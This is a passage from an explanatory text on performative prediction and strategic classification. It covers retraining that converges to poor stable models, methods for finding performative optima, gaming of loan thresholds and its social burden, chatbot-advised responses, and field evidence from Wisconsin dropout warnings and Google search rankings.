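If the bank in the coin example permits models from θ = 0 to θ = ½, then L = 1 and γ = 2. The optimum must lie within 0.2 of the stable model, so between 0.05 and 0.45, which rules out little of the permitted range. The limit on the difference in performative risk is more useful. The optimum's risk can be at most 0.01 lower than the stable model's, while risk varies by 0.067 across the permitted models. The optimum is actually 0.083 away from the stable model, and its risk is 0.0042 lower.

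The bounds are therefore informative when Lε is small compared with γ. The condition for retraining to converge, εβ/γ below one, does not involve L, so retraining can converge reliably even when the bounds are almost uninformative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that L is often large enough to make the distance bound vacuous, and shows how badly a stable model can then perform.

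### When retraining leads to the worst model

Their main example can be read as a story about a shop. The shop gives a product an amount of shelf space θ between 0 and 1. Demand z, the sales per unit of shelf space, rises as the product becomes more visible, so that z = 0.75θ. Sales bring in θz and the space costs ½θ², so the loss is cost minus sales:

ℓ(z; θ) = ½θ² − θz

For any fixed demand, this loss is strongly convex and lowest at θ = z. Suppose the shop starts with θ = 1 and observes a demand of 0.75. It cuts the space to 0.75, demand falls to 0.5625, and it cuts the space again. Here εβ/γ = 0.75, so retraining is certain to converge to the only stable model, θ = 0, where the shop no longer sells the product.

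Substituting z = 0.75θ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −¼θ²

The shop's profit is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at the stable model, θ = 1, where it is 0.25. Every round of retraining reduced the profit. Miller and colleagues show that the gap in profit between the best model and the stable one can be arbitrarily large, since it grows with the range of permitted models.

The performative risk in this example is concave (its graph curves downward), even though the loss is strongly convex. Strong convexity describes how the loss behaves when the model changes and the data stay fixed. In the performative risk the data change too, which can reduce the upward curvature γ by up to 2εβ. In the shop, this leaves a curvature of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The curvature can be negative when εβ/γ exceeds one half, so when the ratio is between one half and one, retraining can converge steadily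 to the model with the highest risk.

Stable models can also do badly when the performative risk is convex. In another of their examples, the average outcome equals the prediction θx for every θ. Every model is therefore stable, and retraining returns whichever one the institution started with. But the outcomes vary more when θ is large, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. Miller and colleagues compare this with a student who stops studying after a model predicts a poor exam result.

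In a third example, the outcome has a fixed average, say 10, but its standard deviation equals the forecast θ. Retraining settles on a forecast of 10 after one round, because 10 is the best guess for any of these distributions. The loss, half the squared error, then averages 50. A forecast of 5 is 5 below the average outcome, but it halves the standard deviation, so the average loss is only 25.

An optimal model can exist even when no stable one does. No forecast is stable for the all-or-nothing drivers of the previous section, but Perdomo and colleagues note that a forecast of ½ is optimal, with a squared error of 0.25.

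### What one deployment can reveal

Data from a single deployment can show whether a model is stable, but not whether it is optimal, because that also depends on models the bank has never deployed. An auditor who judges models by how well they fit such data can even approve a worse model and reject a better one. Suppose the miniature bank is using the stable model, θ = 0.25, when the auditor examines it. The predicted rates are exactly right, and on these records the optimal model would have a higher loss than the stable one (0.1944 against 0.1875). If the bank were using the optimal model instead, the auditor would find that it predicts a default rate of 83.3% where the actual rate is 76.7%, and would probably recommend a correction.

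Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. To find out whether a better model exists, the bank needs either trial deployments or assumptions about how people would react. If the auditor knew that Lε was at most 0.2, the records from θ = 0.25 would show that no permitted model could have a performative risk below 0.1775. But the auditor cannot determine Lε from those records, because it depends on how people react to models the bank has never used.

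### Searching for the optimum

The search is easiest when the performative risk is convex, because a bank that keeps adjusting its model to lower the risk then ends up at the optimum. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if the loss meets the usual conditions, ε is at most γ/(2β), and the distribution map satisfies mixture dominance. Mixture dominance means that, for any two models and a third between them, the data from the third is no harder for any fixed model to predict than the corresponding mixture of data from the first two.

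Mixture dominance holds for any loss when outcomes are yes or no and the probability of yes changes linearly with θ, as in the coin example. In that example, the guaranteed curvature is γ − 2εβ = 1.2, which equals the curvature of PR(θ). Mixture dominance also holds for a location family, in which deployment adds a shift proportional to θ to every data point, if the loss is convex in the data. In some location families, the performative risk is convex however strong the reaction is. One example is a linear forecast of an election margin, scored by squared error, when publishing the forecast shifts the margin in proportion to θ.

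Even when the risk is convex, the bank cannot calculate its slope without knowing how the data react. Derivative-free methods estimate the slope by deploying slightly altered versions of the current model and observing the loss. They require almost no other information about the map, but they are slow. For a model with d parameters, they need on the order of d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a million samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the basic version, each sample requires its own deployment.

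Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for location families. It needs on the order of d/Δ samples, or about a thousand in the same case, provided that a data point has roughly as many entries as the model has parameters. In the first stage, the bank deploys randomly chosen models and uses the results to estimate how far the data shift per unit of θ. It also collects data with θ = 0 to observe the population without any reaction. In the second stage, it uses these estimates to calculate the performative risk of every candidate model and picks the one with the lowest risk, with no further deployments.

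The thousand samples are far fewer than a million, but about half of them come from random models, each deployed once, so a lender using this method would score real applicants with arbitrary rules. The method also assumes the shift is linear. If it isn't, some error remains however much data the lender collects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report Lin and Zrnic's (2024) result that a simple model of how people react can still beat methods without such assumptions when data are scarce and the model is not too far wrong.

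Miller and colleagues tested their two-stage method on a credit-scoring simulator. It converged within a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted weakly to the model, both methods reached clearly higher accuracy than two forms of retraining. When applicants reacted very strongly, outside the range of the theory, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy and the derivative-free method failed. However, the simulated applicants shifted their features linearly, exactly as the two-stage method assumes.

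### Including the model's own effect

Another approach keeps gradient descent and corrects the gradient. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, start from the fact that the slope of the performative risk has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E[ ∇ℓ(z; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ) ], z ∼ D(θ)

Here p(z; θ) is the probability, or probability density, of the data point z when model θ is in use. The first part is the slope for fixed data, which repeated gradient descent already uses. The second part is the effect of the data shifting as θ changes. At the stable model in the coin example, the first part is zero, so repeated gradient descent stops. The second part is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would reduce the loss.

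To estimate the second part, the bank must know what type of distribution the data follow, for example a normal distribution with a fixed spread and an average that depends on θ in an unknown way. After each deployment the bank estimates the average, and by comparing recent deployments it estimates how the average changes with the model. This requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so with a ten-parameter model the bank must take ten ordinary steps before the first corrected one. Each later step requires one more deployment. The proof that the method converges also assumes that the performative risk is convex.

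In one simulation, a seller sets prices for five goods, and demand for each good falls as its price rises. Retraining kept every price at the permitted maximum because it treats demand as fixed, and at any fixed positive demand a higher price brings in more money. The corrected method found the prices that brought in the most revenue. In a simulated spam filter, it reduced the loss by about 9% compared with ordinary gradient descent. In a regression with a large gap between the stable and optimal models, it reduced the loss more than tenfold. All the data were synthetic and suited to the method's assumptions.

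### Searching without convexity

When the performative risk has several valleys, going downhill can end in the wrong one, and the bank has to explore more widely. This resembles a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns about each machine's payout only by playing it. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that the bank learns more than the player does. After deploying θ it sees the resulting data, not just its own loss, and it can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on them. The performative risk of θ′ must then satisfy

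DPR(θ, θ′) − Lε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + Lε‖θ − θ′‖

The bank can rule out a model whose lower limit is above another model's upper limit. In the coin example with Lε = 0.2, suppose the bank has deployed only θ = 0.25, with a risk of 0.1875. On the resulting data, θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25. Deploying θ = 0 could lower this by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so its performative risk is at least 0.20. That is above 0.1875, so the bank can rule out θ = 0 without deploying it. The same calculation rules out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45, which leaves the same interval as the distance bound.

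The method repeats this with more deployments and tighter limits until only nearly optimal models remain. It doesn't require convexity or a formula for the reaction, but the bank must know L and an upper bound on ε. If the bound is too low, the bank may discard the optimal model.

After T deployments, the final model's excess risk is at most of the order

T^(−1/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d is at most the number of parameters and can be smaller if few models are close to optimal. With Lε = 1 and d = 1, getting within 0.1 of the optimum takes about a thousand deployments. With d = 10, it takes about a trillion, so the method is practical only for models with very few effective parameters or for populations that barely react.

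Jagadeesan and colleagues also bound the performative regret of the search, which is the total amount by which the deployed models' performative risk exceeds that of the optimum. This standard is harder to meet than the regret in the previous section, which compared the deployed models with one fixed model on the same data. For performative regret, the fixed model is evaluated on the data it would have produced itself, which the bank never observes. If the data shift linearly, a variant of the method has an average regret per deployment that falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, even when the performative risk is not convex.

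### Changing people and learning from them

All these methods learn about people by deploying models that change those people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how this affects the value of the data. Suppose an employment agency tries a model in one region and wants to know how it would perform across the country. Ordinary learning theory puts an upper limit on the difference between the error in the sample and the error in the population, and this limit falls as the sample grows. If people react to the model, the limit has a second term, which grows with the share of the sample that changed. A larger sample reduces this term only if that share falls.

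In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The model then looks accurate in the trial region but fails everywhere else. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the more a model changes the people it learns from, the less it can reliably learn about others.

They illustrate the bound with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, the gap between sample and population error is at most about 0.3. The people who changed account for 0.29 of this bound, and ordinary sampling accounts for 0.01. The bound is large for the logistic loss they use, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.69. But the records contain no actual predictions, so the changes may not have been caused by any model. The bound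 also describes the worst case, so a higher bound need not mean a higher error.

Rodemann and colleagues prove that the model trained before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee. Data from later rounds are still useful because they show how many people react, which makes the first model's guarantee more precise. Retraining does almost the opposite, since it discards the first model and fits a new one to the people the first one changed.

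### Learning and steering

A model can have a low performative risk for two reasons. If φ is the model in use and θ is its replacement, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's risk as follows:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [ PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ) ]

Learning, in the ordinary sense, reduces the first term, which is the loss on the current data. Steering reduces the term in brackets, which is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data. When the miniature bank moves from the stable model to the optimal one, its loss on the current data rises by 0.0069, but the change in the data lowers the loss by 0.0111, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

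How much a firm can steer depends on its position as well as on its model. A navigation service with millions of users can change the traffic, while a small competitor with the same model can't. Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2022, called performative power:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

Here f is an action open to the firm, such as deploying a different model, and u is a person it deals with. The data point z(u) describes that person now, z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. Performative power is the largest average change the firm could cause. Unlike the sensitivity ε, it also depends on how much the firm can change what it does.

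Suppose the bank uses θ = 0.25 and may choose any θ from 0 to 0.5. It can then move θ by at most 0.25, which changes each group's default probability by 5 percentage points. If dist is 1 for a changed outcome and 0 otherwise, and everyone in a group reacts in the same direction, the bank's performative power is 0.05, meaning it can change the outcome for one applicant in twenty.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that a firm's gain from steering is at most a constant times its performative power. A firm with no performative power can only adapt to current conditions, like a small seller who must accept the market price. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch. A later section covers attempts to measure performative power on real platforms.

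Researchers disagree about whether lower risk achieved by steering is a benefit. Izzo and colleagues call minimal performative loss the primary objective of training, and criticise earlier work for aiming at stability instead. Their position is hard to object to if the loss includes everything that matters, because the loss after deployment is the one the institution and the public experience. Steering can also be the purpose of a prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students may not graduate in order to help them, and the job training in the German example has a similar aim.

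But prediction error is a poor measure of success in such cases. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of dropping out, and extra help reduces it to 50%. A correct forecast has an average squared error of 0.16 without the help and 0.25 with it, so a school that minimised performative risk would withhold the help.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several ways in which a model can have low risk for the institution and still harm others. A default costs the lender money and also impoverishes the borrower, but the lender's loss function usually leaves out the harm to the borrower. They also cite Martin (2023) on "predatory predictions", where economic incentives combine with performativity to favour false alarms.

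Miller and colleagues, who developed methods for finding the optimum, say that the choice of loss must balance accuracy against such side effects. In the miniature bank, one could add a penalty to the loss equal to c times the gap between the two groups' default rates. The optimum then becomes θ = (1 − c)/3. With c = 0.25 it is 0.25, the same as the stable model, and with c = 1 it is 0, so the best model treats all applicants alike. One can calculate the optimum for any c, but somebody has to choose c by deciding how much the gap matters.

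## What happens when people adapt to a classifier on purpose?

The distribution map D(θ) describes how the data change in response to a model, whatever the cause. If people know the rule and want a particular result from it, a researcher can derive their response from what they would gain. This is the subject of strategic classification. The usual model, set out in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), is a game in two moves.

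First, an institution publishes a rule f, which gives each set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each person then chooses new features x′, at a cost c(x, x′), to gain as much as possible:

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Δ(x) is the person's best response. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their features only if they can reach acceptance for less than 2. The institution's score is the share of people it classifies correctly after they change their features. The correct decision depends on the original features, so the changes affect what the institution sees but not which decision is correct.

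### A published loan threshold

Suppose a bank sees one feature of each applicant, a credit score from 0 to 100, and applicants are spread evenly over that range. Applicants whose original score is 60 or more will repay, and the rest will default. A loan is worth $2,000 to an applicant. Each extra point costs $200, say in fees for accounts that look good on a credit record, so nobody will pay for ten points or more.

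If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who scores between 50 and 60 raises their score to exactly 60. This costs $400 for an applicant with 58 points and $1,800 for one with 51. An applicant with 49 would have to pay $2,200, so they don't try. The bank now mistakenly lends to a tenth of all applicants. If it publishes a threshold of 70 instead, only applicants above 60 can afford to reach it, and every decision is correct.

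| Published threshold | Original scores accepted | Correct decisions | Average cost of acceptance for those who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | above 50 | 90% | $0 |
| 65 | above 55 | 95% | $63 |
| 70 | above 60 | 100% | $250 |
| 75 | above 65 | 95% | $563 |

The bank raises the threshold by exactly the number of points that applicants are willing to add to their scores, so it has to know what a point costs them. If a point really cost $100, applicants could add 20 points, and a threshold of 70 would again admit everyone who started above 50.

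Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold is the best rule for a broad class of costs. In the simplest case, each set of features x has a value g(x), and changing from x to x′ costs g(x′) − g(x), or nothing if g(x′) is lower. People who change will choose the accepted features with the lowest value of g, so that value alone determines who gets in. The institution can therefore replace any rule with "accept if g(x) is at least t" and still accept the same people. It can then find the best t by trying different values on past data.

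With several features, this rule can look odd because, if g is the sum of what each feature costs, it weights features by cost and not by how well they predict. Books at home would count for little in school admissions because they are cheap. The result relies on people being able to trade one feature for another at no loss, as if a family could sell its books and spend the money on tutoring. For arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. No efficient method can do it in general unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

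Many institutions keep their rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak, that outsiders can infer them from decisions, and that the law sometimes requires disclosure. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated the spammers' gaming. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and its assumptions about how hard gaming is were substantially wrong.

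### The best response as a distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. For any model θ, the following steps produce a data point from D(θ):

1. Draw a person with features x and outcome y from the population as it was before any deployment.
2. Calculate the person's best response to θ.
3. Record the new features together with the old outcome y.

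The performative risk is the institution's average loss over D(θ), after people have adapted. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, the performative risk is 0.10 for the loan threshold of 60 and 0 for the threshold of 70.

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) then responds. The leader's best move, given that the follower will respond optimally, is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Here that move is the rule with the lowest loss after people have adapted, which is also the performatively optimal model. A bank that knows the costs and the original population can calculate it without trial deployments.

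The best response is especially simple if people care about the score itself and not about a cutoff. Suppose θ lists the weight of each feature in a default-risk score θ · x, and applicants want that score to be low. If changing features costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), an applicant maximises

−θ · x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε)

At the maximum, the slope −θ − (x′ − x)/ε is zero, which gives

x′ = x − εθ

If a feature has a weight of 0.5 and ε is 0.2, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.1. Doubling ε halves the cost of any given change and doubles how far people move. Replacing θ with θ′ moves each person by ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the cost parameter ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. The theorem on repeated retraining therefore applies if the loss meets its other conditions.

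### A credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on this model with 18,357 real credit records, about 45% of which came from people who had defaulted. The simulated applicants could change three of the ten features in each record, namely how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. They changed these features exactly according to the formula above, without affecting whether they defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with a small penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex.

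Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. The theorem guarantees convergence for ε below γ/β, which in this simulation was at most 0.027. Only one of the values tested, 0.01, was below this limit, but retraining also converged at some higher values. Repeated gradient descent converged for small ε too, although none of the values tested met the stricter condition that guarantees this.

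The guaranteed range is very narrow. The features were scaled to a standard deviation of one, so at ε = 0.01 an applicant facing a weight of 1 on a feature changes that feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The simulation suggests that retraining can work under much stronger reactions than the theorem covers, at least if people follow the formula.

### Hard cutoffs

Applicants react more abruptly when the bank only accepts or rejects. An applicant with a score of 55 will climb almost ten points if the threshold is just below 65, but will not move if it is 65. As with the cutoff for extra help at school, these jumps break the sensitivity condition only if many people share a score. Here scores are evenly spread, so raising the threshold by a point shifts the average score by only about 0.2 points. Even so, the theorem does not cover the bank's retraining, because the bank is minimizing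 its number of wrong decisions, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

Suppose the bank starts at 60, ignores gaming, and retrains using thresholds in whole points. Its records show a cluster of applicants at exactly 60, almost all of whom default, so the best fit is 61. The applicants then climb to 61, and the bank moves to 62. It stops at 65, where half of the clustered applicants repay and a higher threshold would turn away too many good customers. At that point 95% of decisions are correct, and the bank never discovers that 70 would be better.

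If one applicant in five never reacts to the threshold, it no longer settles at a stable value. The bank raises it only as far as 64. Its records then include people with scores between 60 and 64 who did not raise them and who would repay, so the best fit drops back to 60. The threshold cycles through 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 forever. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that no stable rule exists in the standard model if any fraction of randomly chosen people do not respond strategically.

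They also argue that the model describes real populations poorly. If everyone responded perfectly to a cutoff, scores would pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show neither at 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but teachers, who knew the mark and could adjust the grades, caused the jump. It disappeared after a grading reform. The credit data are weaker evidence than they seem, because lenders use different cutoffs and other information, which would spread out any pile-up. A smooth distribution also shows only that people don't game a cutoff with perfect precision, and they may still be gaming it.

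Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each person reacts optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some people then overshoot the cutoff and others fall short, so the population's overall response changes gradually as the rule changes, and stable rules exist again. The best threshold is also less strict than in the standard model. To estimate the distribution map, the bank needs to learn people's costs and the size of their errors, which it could do by studying individuals instead of deploying trial models.

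### Gaming and improvement

In the loan example so far, gaining ten points has had no effect on whether an applicant repays. But a person who pays off debts to get a better score may become a safer borrower. Suppose every gained point predicts repayment as well as an original one. With a threshold of 60, applicants who start between 50 and 60 climb to 60 and then repay, so the bank makes no mistakes and lends to half of all applicants. Raising the threshold to 70 would prevent no defaults, but it would cut lending to 40% of applicants and make those who start between 60 and 70 raise their scores unnecessarily.

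The institution would therefore like to reward improvement and ignore gaming. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on designing classifiers that create such incentives. But the two are hard to tell apart. People with many open credit lines may have repaid more often in the past, but the institution can't tell from that alone whether opening another line would make anyone more likely to repay. If it wouldn't, a rule that favors people with more credit lines rewards gaming.

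Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this difficulty is unavoidable. Any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must also solve a non-trivial causal inference problem, working out what would happen if people changed a feature. More records of the same kind do not generally solve such problems, so the bank needs experiments or defensible assumptions about causes.

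### Who pays for a stricter rule

The threshold of 70 protects the bank from gaming at the expense of honest applicants. Someone with an original score of 62 would have repaid anyway, but must now spend $1,600 to prove it. Milli and colleagues measure this with the social burden, the average cost of acceptance for people who deserve it:

B(f) = E[ lowest cost of reaching acceptance under f ], averaged over people with y = 1

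The last column of the loan table shows this burden, which is what it would cost each person to be accepted, whether or not they decide to adapt.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict always arises when people's changes are pure gaming and features that signal a better outcome are harder to reach. Let τ₀ be the best threshold for a population that does not react (60 in the example). Lowering the threshold below τ₀ admits more people who should be rejected, so the institution can become more accurate only by raising it. A higher threshold never makes acceptance easier for anyone. Any threshold more accurate than τ₀ therefore has a higher social burden, and the Stackelberg equilibrium has the highest burden of all the thresholds worth considering.

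The burden can also fall unequally. If a second group of applicants has the same scores but pays $400 per point, its burden at a threshold of 70 is $500 instead of $250. Members of this group will raise their scores by at most five points, so the bank also loses those who start between 60 and 65, an eighth of the group's creditworthy applicants. When the bank raises the threshold, the gap between the two groups' burdens grows. Milli and colleagues prove that it also grows if both groups pay the same price per point but the creditworthy members of one group start with lower scores.

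In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A stricter threshold would therefore place a larger extra burden on Black borrowers, if each additional point is equally hard for everyone to gain, whatever their score. They assumed how hard it is to raise a score and did not measure it, so the data show the difference in scores but not the size of the burden.

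They recommend choosing a threshold between the two extremes to suit the case. For example, an aid organisation that uses a classifier after a disaster has limited resources, so it has to guard against false claims. But people in real need may find it very hard to produce better evidence, so the most accurate rule could be cruel to them.

### Who moves first

The loan example assumes that the bank commits to a threshold and applicants have time to adapt fully before it changes. Online platforms can update their classifiers much faster than users adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower side, here the users, then becomes the leader in the Stackelberg game.

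Suppose a spam filter stays in place for months. Spammers have time to find the emails most likely to get through, so the filter's designer leads and the spammers follow. If the designer retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the roles reverse. A spammer's success over the week then depends on how the filter will react to the new emails, not on the filter in use when the spammer wrote them. Drivers for a ride-hailing company used this kind of foresight when they logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and logged back on.

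Zrnic and colleagues prove that simple learning methods reach the equilibrium for each case if one side updates much faster than the other. An institution can therefore choose who leads by choosing how often to retrain. When it uses logistic regression and people can change their features but not their outcomes, both sides do better if the people lead. A plausible reason is that manipulation is less attractive when the model will soon adjust to it. People then put less effort into manipulation, and their features remain informative.

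The result treats the people as a single player who considers how the model will change in response to the whole group. The drivers had to coordinate to act this way. A single loan applicant has almost no effect on the next model, so each applicant may still gain from gaming even if they would all be better off with less of it.

### Do people find the best response?

Most research still assumes that people respond to a classifier in the best possible way. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes training against an idealised best response as the most common approach. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested the assumption on 100 people in the United States in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*.

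The participants advised an imaginary relative who had ten hours to improve a college application. A bar chart showed them truthfully how much weight an AI system gave to each part, such as the résumé, the cover letter or an interview. The first four hours spent on any part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. Participants saw either two or four parts, with either similar or unequal weights. The numbers who found the best allocation were:

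| Parts of the application | Similar weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 21 of 27 | 5 of 24 |
| Four | 14 of 25 | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, falling short by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 participants put time into the least important part, where any effort was wasted. The stakes were hypothetical, and real applicants might try harder. But they rarely see the exact weights, and real rules usually have far more than four features.

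When people are bad at gaming an institution's rule, the institution may benefit, but Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that it can also lose. In the loan example, the threshold of 70 works only because creditworthy applicants between 60 and 70 manage to reach it. If they put their effort into the wrong features and fall short, the bank rejects good customers. This can happen even when the bank knows about these errors and chooses its rule accordingly.

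*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites this study among the evidence that people depart substantially from the rational model. The paper proposes a version of strategic classification based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

People may also ask a chatbot what to do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and had them follow advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, three OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. The chatbots did not see the decision rule. The resulting increases in people's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

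| Setting | Calculated best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

GPT-5 could exceed the calculated response because following its advice sometimes took more effort than the higher score was worth. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model reasonably approximates the average effect of chatbot advice. Their conclusion fits four of the settings fairly well, but not loan approval, where the advice achieved at most about a tenth of the predicted increase.

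In the loan setting, the calculated best response put most of the effort into taking out real-estate loans and even reduced monthly income, because the bank's fitted rule happened to reward both. GPT-5 gave the conventional advice to reduce debt and earn more, which barely changed the score. This advice lowered people's true chance of repaying by 0.002 when the simulation assumed the bank's rule was exactly right, but raised it by 0.092 when repayment was assumed to follow a more complex pattern. Under that second assumption, the calculated best response raised it by only 0.025. A chatbot that could see the rule, or test it with repeated applications, might well have found the real-estate loophole.

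## How strong are these effects where they have been measured?

Most papers on performative prediction simulate the reaction to the model. In the previous section's credit-scoring simulation, for example, the researchers chose the sensitivity ε and used a formula to determine how every applicant reacted. Such simulations show how an algorithm performs under an assumed reaction, but not how strongly real borrowers react. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed methods only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

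The few field measurements differ widely. In web search, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by almost half. In Wisconsin's schools, researchers could not distinguish the effect of a dropout warning from zero.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time, and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. The department advised schools to help the high-risk group first. If the system worked, a student labeled high risk would get help because of the label and graduate, making the prediction wrong.

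Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the records of about 215,000 students and found that the system ranked them well by risk. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. When one random student who graduated on time was paired with one who did not, the system had rated the on-time graduate as lower-risk about 80% of the time. This measure, called the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

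To find out whether the labels affected graduation, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These students had almost the same score, so a jump in graduation at the cutoff would probably come from the label. Among 1,888 students very close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2 to 11.6). At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

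These results are inconclusive, so the labels may still have had an effect. A gain of five percentage points would be valuable to the students who received the high-risk label, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 11% of students received that label. Even if all of them gained 4.8 points, the statewide rate would rise by about half a point, or some 340 extra graduates in a year group of 65,000, and the data used to retrain the model would hardly change.

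The design cannot show what happened to students far from the cutoff, who may have needed help most. It also measures only the label's effect. Schools could see the underlying scores, and if counsellors acted on those, students on both sides of the cutoff would have got similar help and the comparison would miss the effect of that help. The estimate could also be too high if counsellors gave labelled students time they would otherwise have spent on students just above the cutoff.

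A weak effect could mean that schools ignored the warnings or that their help did not work. The estimates cover only the districts that logged in at least once a year, which were about two thirds of the total. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not prescribe how schools should respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. It is therefore hard to tell which explanation is right.

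Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also describe two earlier trials that randomly assigned whole schools to use a warning system or not. The first, in 2014, covered 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in schools with the system, but suspensions and the share of students with low grade averages had not changed. The second, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in the first trial. Both trials captured effects on all students in a school but ended too soon to measure graduation.

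### The power of a search ranking

The clearest evidence of a strong effect comes from web search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures how much traffic such changes can redirect. This amount is an instance of performative power, the largest average change a firm could cause by its choice of action.

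The researchers could not alter Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, it picked an arrangement at random, including one that left the page unchanged. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently at first because they knew they were in a study.

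With the normal ranking, the top result got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it got 24%. The relative losses were:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the result that moved down |
|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | More than 50% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |
| First result moved to second place, with ads and shopping boxes added | 66% |

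The last figure comes from the 3.2% of cases where Google showed a shopping box. The researchers estimated the effect of adding ads and boxes by hiding them on some pages, because the extension never added anything.

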